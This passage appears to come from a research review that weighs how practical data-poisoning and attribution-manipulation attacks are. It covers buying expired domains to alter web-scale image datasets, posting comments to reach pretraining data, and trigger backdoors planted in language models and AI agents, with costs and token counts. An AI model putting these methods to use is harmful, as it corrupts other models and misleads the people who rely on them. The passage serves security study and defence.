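The Shadow Attack needs samples from the developer's distribution. Public samples are probably least representative in the markets where sellers have most to gain, because a developer has little reason to pay for data it can collect from the web. A seller could still learn something about that distribution from its own catalogue and those of its competitors.

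### Queries and fine-tuning services

More organisations allow queries than share parameters or data, but they often allow too few for the published attacks. The Outlier Attack needs about 157,000 queries to alter 100 images of handwritten digits. At most 17% of the survey respondents allowed that many, and nearly all of those set no limit. 36.5% allowed none, and about 16% allowed fewer than 100. An organisation that sets no limit can easily introduce one, so an attack that depends on unlimited queries may not work for long.

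Any customer of a fine-tuning service can get outcome feedback by training a model and then testing it. Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, and the tests on Kimi-K2.5 and Google's AutoML used similar services. Cost is a small obstacle for models that fit on one processor, since the 1,500 short runs in *Pick Your Poison* would cost at most about $150.

The customer still doesn't know what clean data the victim will use, but the amount may not matter much. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. This is compatible with the complete failures in *Pick Your Poison* after the clean data doubled, because those occurred under full-batch training with deliberately few poisoned examples, while Souly and colleagues used batches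 of 32. An attacker who can add enough examples probably doesn't need to know the size of the victim's dataset, but one who relies on a few carefully chosen examples might.

### Whether outsiders can change the data

The survey's researchers compared 16 poisoning papers with practice. In 13 of them, the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three, more than that. The researchers call such fractions impractical. This criticism applies less to attacks guided by attribution, since Infusion, gradient matching and the Shadow Attack mostly needed control of 1% of the data or less. Their assumption that the attacker can change particular examples is more demanding.

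Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an outsider could change existing examples. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain's owner lets it expire, someone else can buy it and change the images that later users download. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets.

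An attacker who buys domains that host a dataset's images needs the published list of addresses but no knowledge of any model. However, the attacker can only choose among domains that are for sale, and those may not host the images with the most useful influence scores. The attacker also can't change the captions. Six of the ten datasets have since added checks that let users detect altered files.

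For attackers who add text instead of replacing it, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often a comment posted on somebody else's web page would reach a training set:

- 3.4% of the pages sampled from Common Crawl had comments.
- 71.9% of comments placed on such pages survived the conversion to plain text.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters.

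Multiplying these gives 0.13%. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents, so at this rate an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. But only about 6,300 of those would have comments, and the attacker could skip the rest. The researchers simulated the process instead of posting on real sites, whose defences against automated comments might block many attempts.

The comparison with 250 documents also makes the attack look easier than the evidence supports. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. In those experiments, 250 documents taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would be enough.

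### Whether simple insertion survives later training

The study of web comments tested whether poisoning survives the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues didn't test for their backdoor. The poison was text that favoured one brand over another. When it made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the difference was 2.6 points. The smallest model kept a larger share of the effect.

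Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite relationship with size: their backdoor worked more often on larger models. The backdoor makes an AI agent take a harmful action when its input contains a trigger. The attacker could add text to the pretraining data but knew nothing about the architecture, the clean data or the later training. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and then trained them as agents on clean data, which did not remove the backdoor.

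Success varied greatly with the kind of trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, one kind made the largest model produce the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of the test prompts, while another did so on only 10.5%. A 0.1% rate is about 100 million poisoned tokens, far more than Souly and colleagues used. But the attack still sometimes worked at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 tokens in 250 of their documents.

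The two studies may have reached different conclusions about size because they planted different behaviours. Ordinary fine-tuning includes many questions and answers that could change a model's general preferences, but it may never include the trigger for a backdoor.

None of these insertion attacks uses influence scores. An attacker who can add enough text therefore has a simpler option than Infusion, which requires a proxy model, a sample of the data and the ability to edit the documents it selects. Influence scores would be more useful to an attacker who can change only a few existing examples or must avoid adding conspicuous text.

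### Payments that depend on attribution

Attacks that raise attribution scores are worthwhile only if something valuable depends on the scores. The top-k payments in the studies of data sellers were hypothetical, but some companies have announced related arrangements. In September 2025, the Swedish music-rights society STIM introduced a licence for AI companies to train on its members' songs. The licence requires technology from the company Sureel to trace generated music back to those songs. Musical AI offers attribution to developers of music generators. ProRata, which runs an AI answer engine, has promised to share half its revenue with publishers according to how much their work contributes to the answers.

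These arrangements measure different things. A music service that estimates how recordings affected a trained model is doing the kind of data attribution the attacks require. An answer engine can instead compare an answer with the articles it retrieved, without estimating how training data affected the parameters. The attacks on gradients would not apply to that comparison, although a publisher might find other ways to make its articles look more important. When a data marketplace sells a dataset at an agreed price, attribution scores don't affect the payment.

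The announcements alone don't show that anyone's income depends on influence functions, TRAK or a similar score. To judge whether the published attacks would work, a musician would need to know what the system compares, which generated songs count and whether payment depends on rank or on the size of the score. The company that runs the attribution system knows this, but a musician may see only a royalty statement. If the statement lists earnings for each song, it provides slow outcome feedback. The musician could release different versions of a song and compare their earnings, although changes in how often people generate music would obscure the results.

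An attacker who knows music might also need to know less about the model. *Investigating Domain-Specific Attacks on Data Attribution* (2026), a student project, reports changing attribution scores for music written as notes with patterns such as chords and arpeggios. This suggests that a composer could find useful changes without computing gradients. The project did not attack a service that pays musicians.

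### What real attackers have done

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found reported cases of poisoning and of evasion, which means altering an input to fool a trained model. These reports don't show that the attackers used influence scores or surrogates.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for more sophisticated attacks and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients. They also examined roughly 9,000 web pages that had confused a security company's phishing detector in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike the training data, and in a small sample of the rest the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

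Similarly, in a competition to fool a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers choose the method that works with the least effort, and that researchers should count human effort as well as queries and computing time. By that standard, an attacker who can post a few thousand comments has little reason to train surrogate models to choose a hundred documents.

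Lists of "real-world" attacks can include demonstrations with no malicious attacker. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines cases mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and some of them were demonstrations by academics against real products. Such a demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but it isn't evidence that anyone has a reason to carry it out.

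In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeated that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade intrusion detectors, but it cited Apruzzese and colleagues instead of reporting a new search. The evidence that such attacks are absent is therefore mostly several years old, and little of it concerns attribution.

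Poisoning is also harder to detect than phishing, so an absence of reports is weaker evidence that it isn't happening. Investigators can examine a copy of a phishing page, but they may never notice a few altered training examples, and a seller whose scores rise slightly may seem to have unusually useful data. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.
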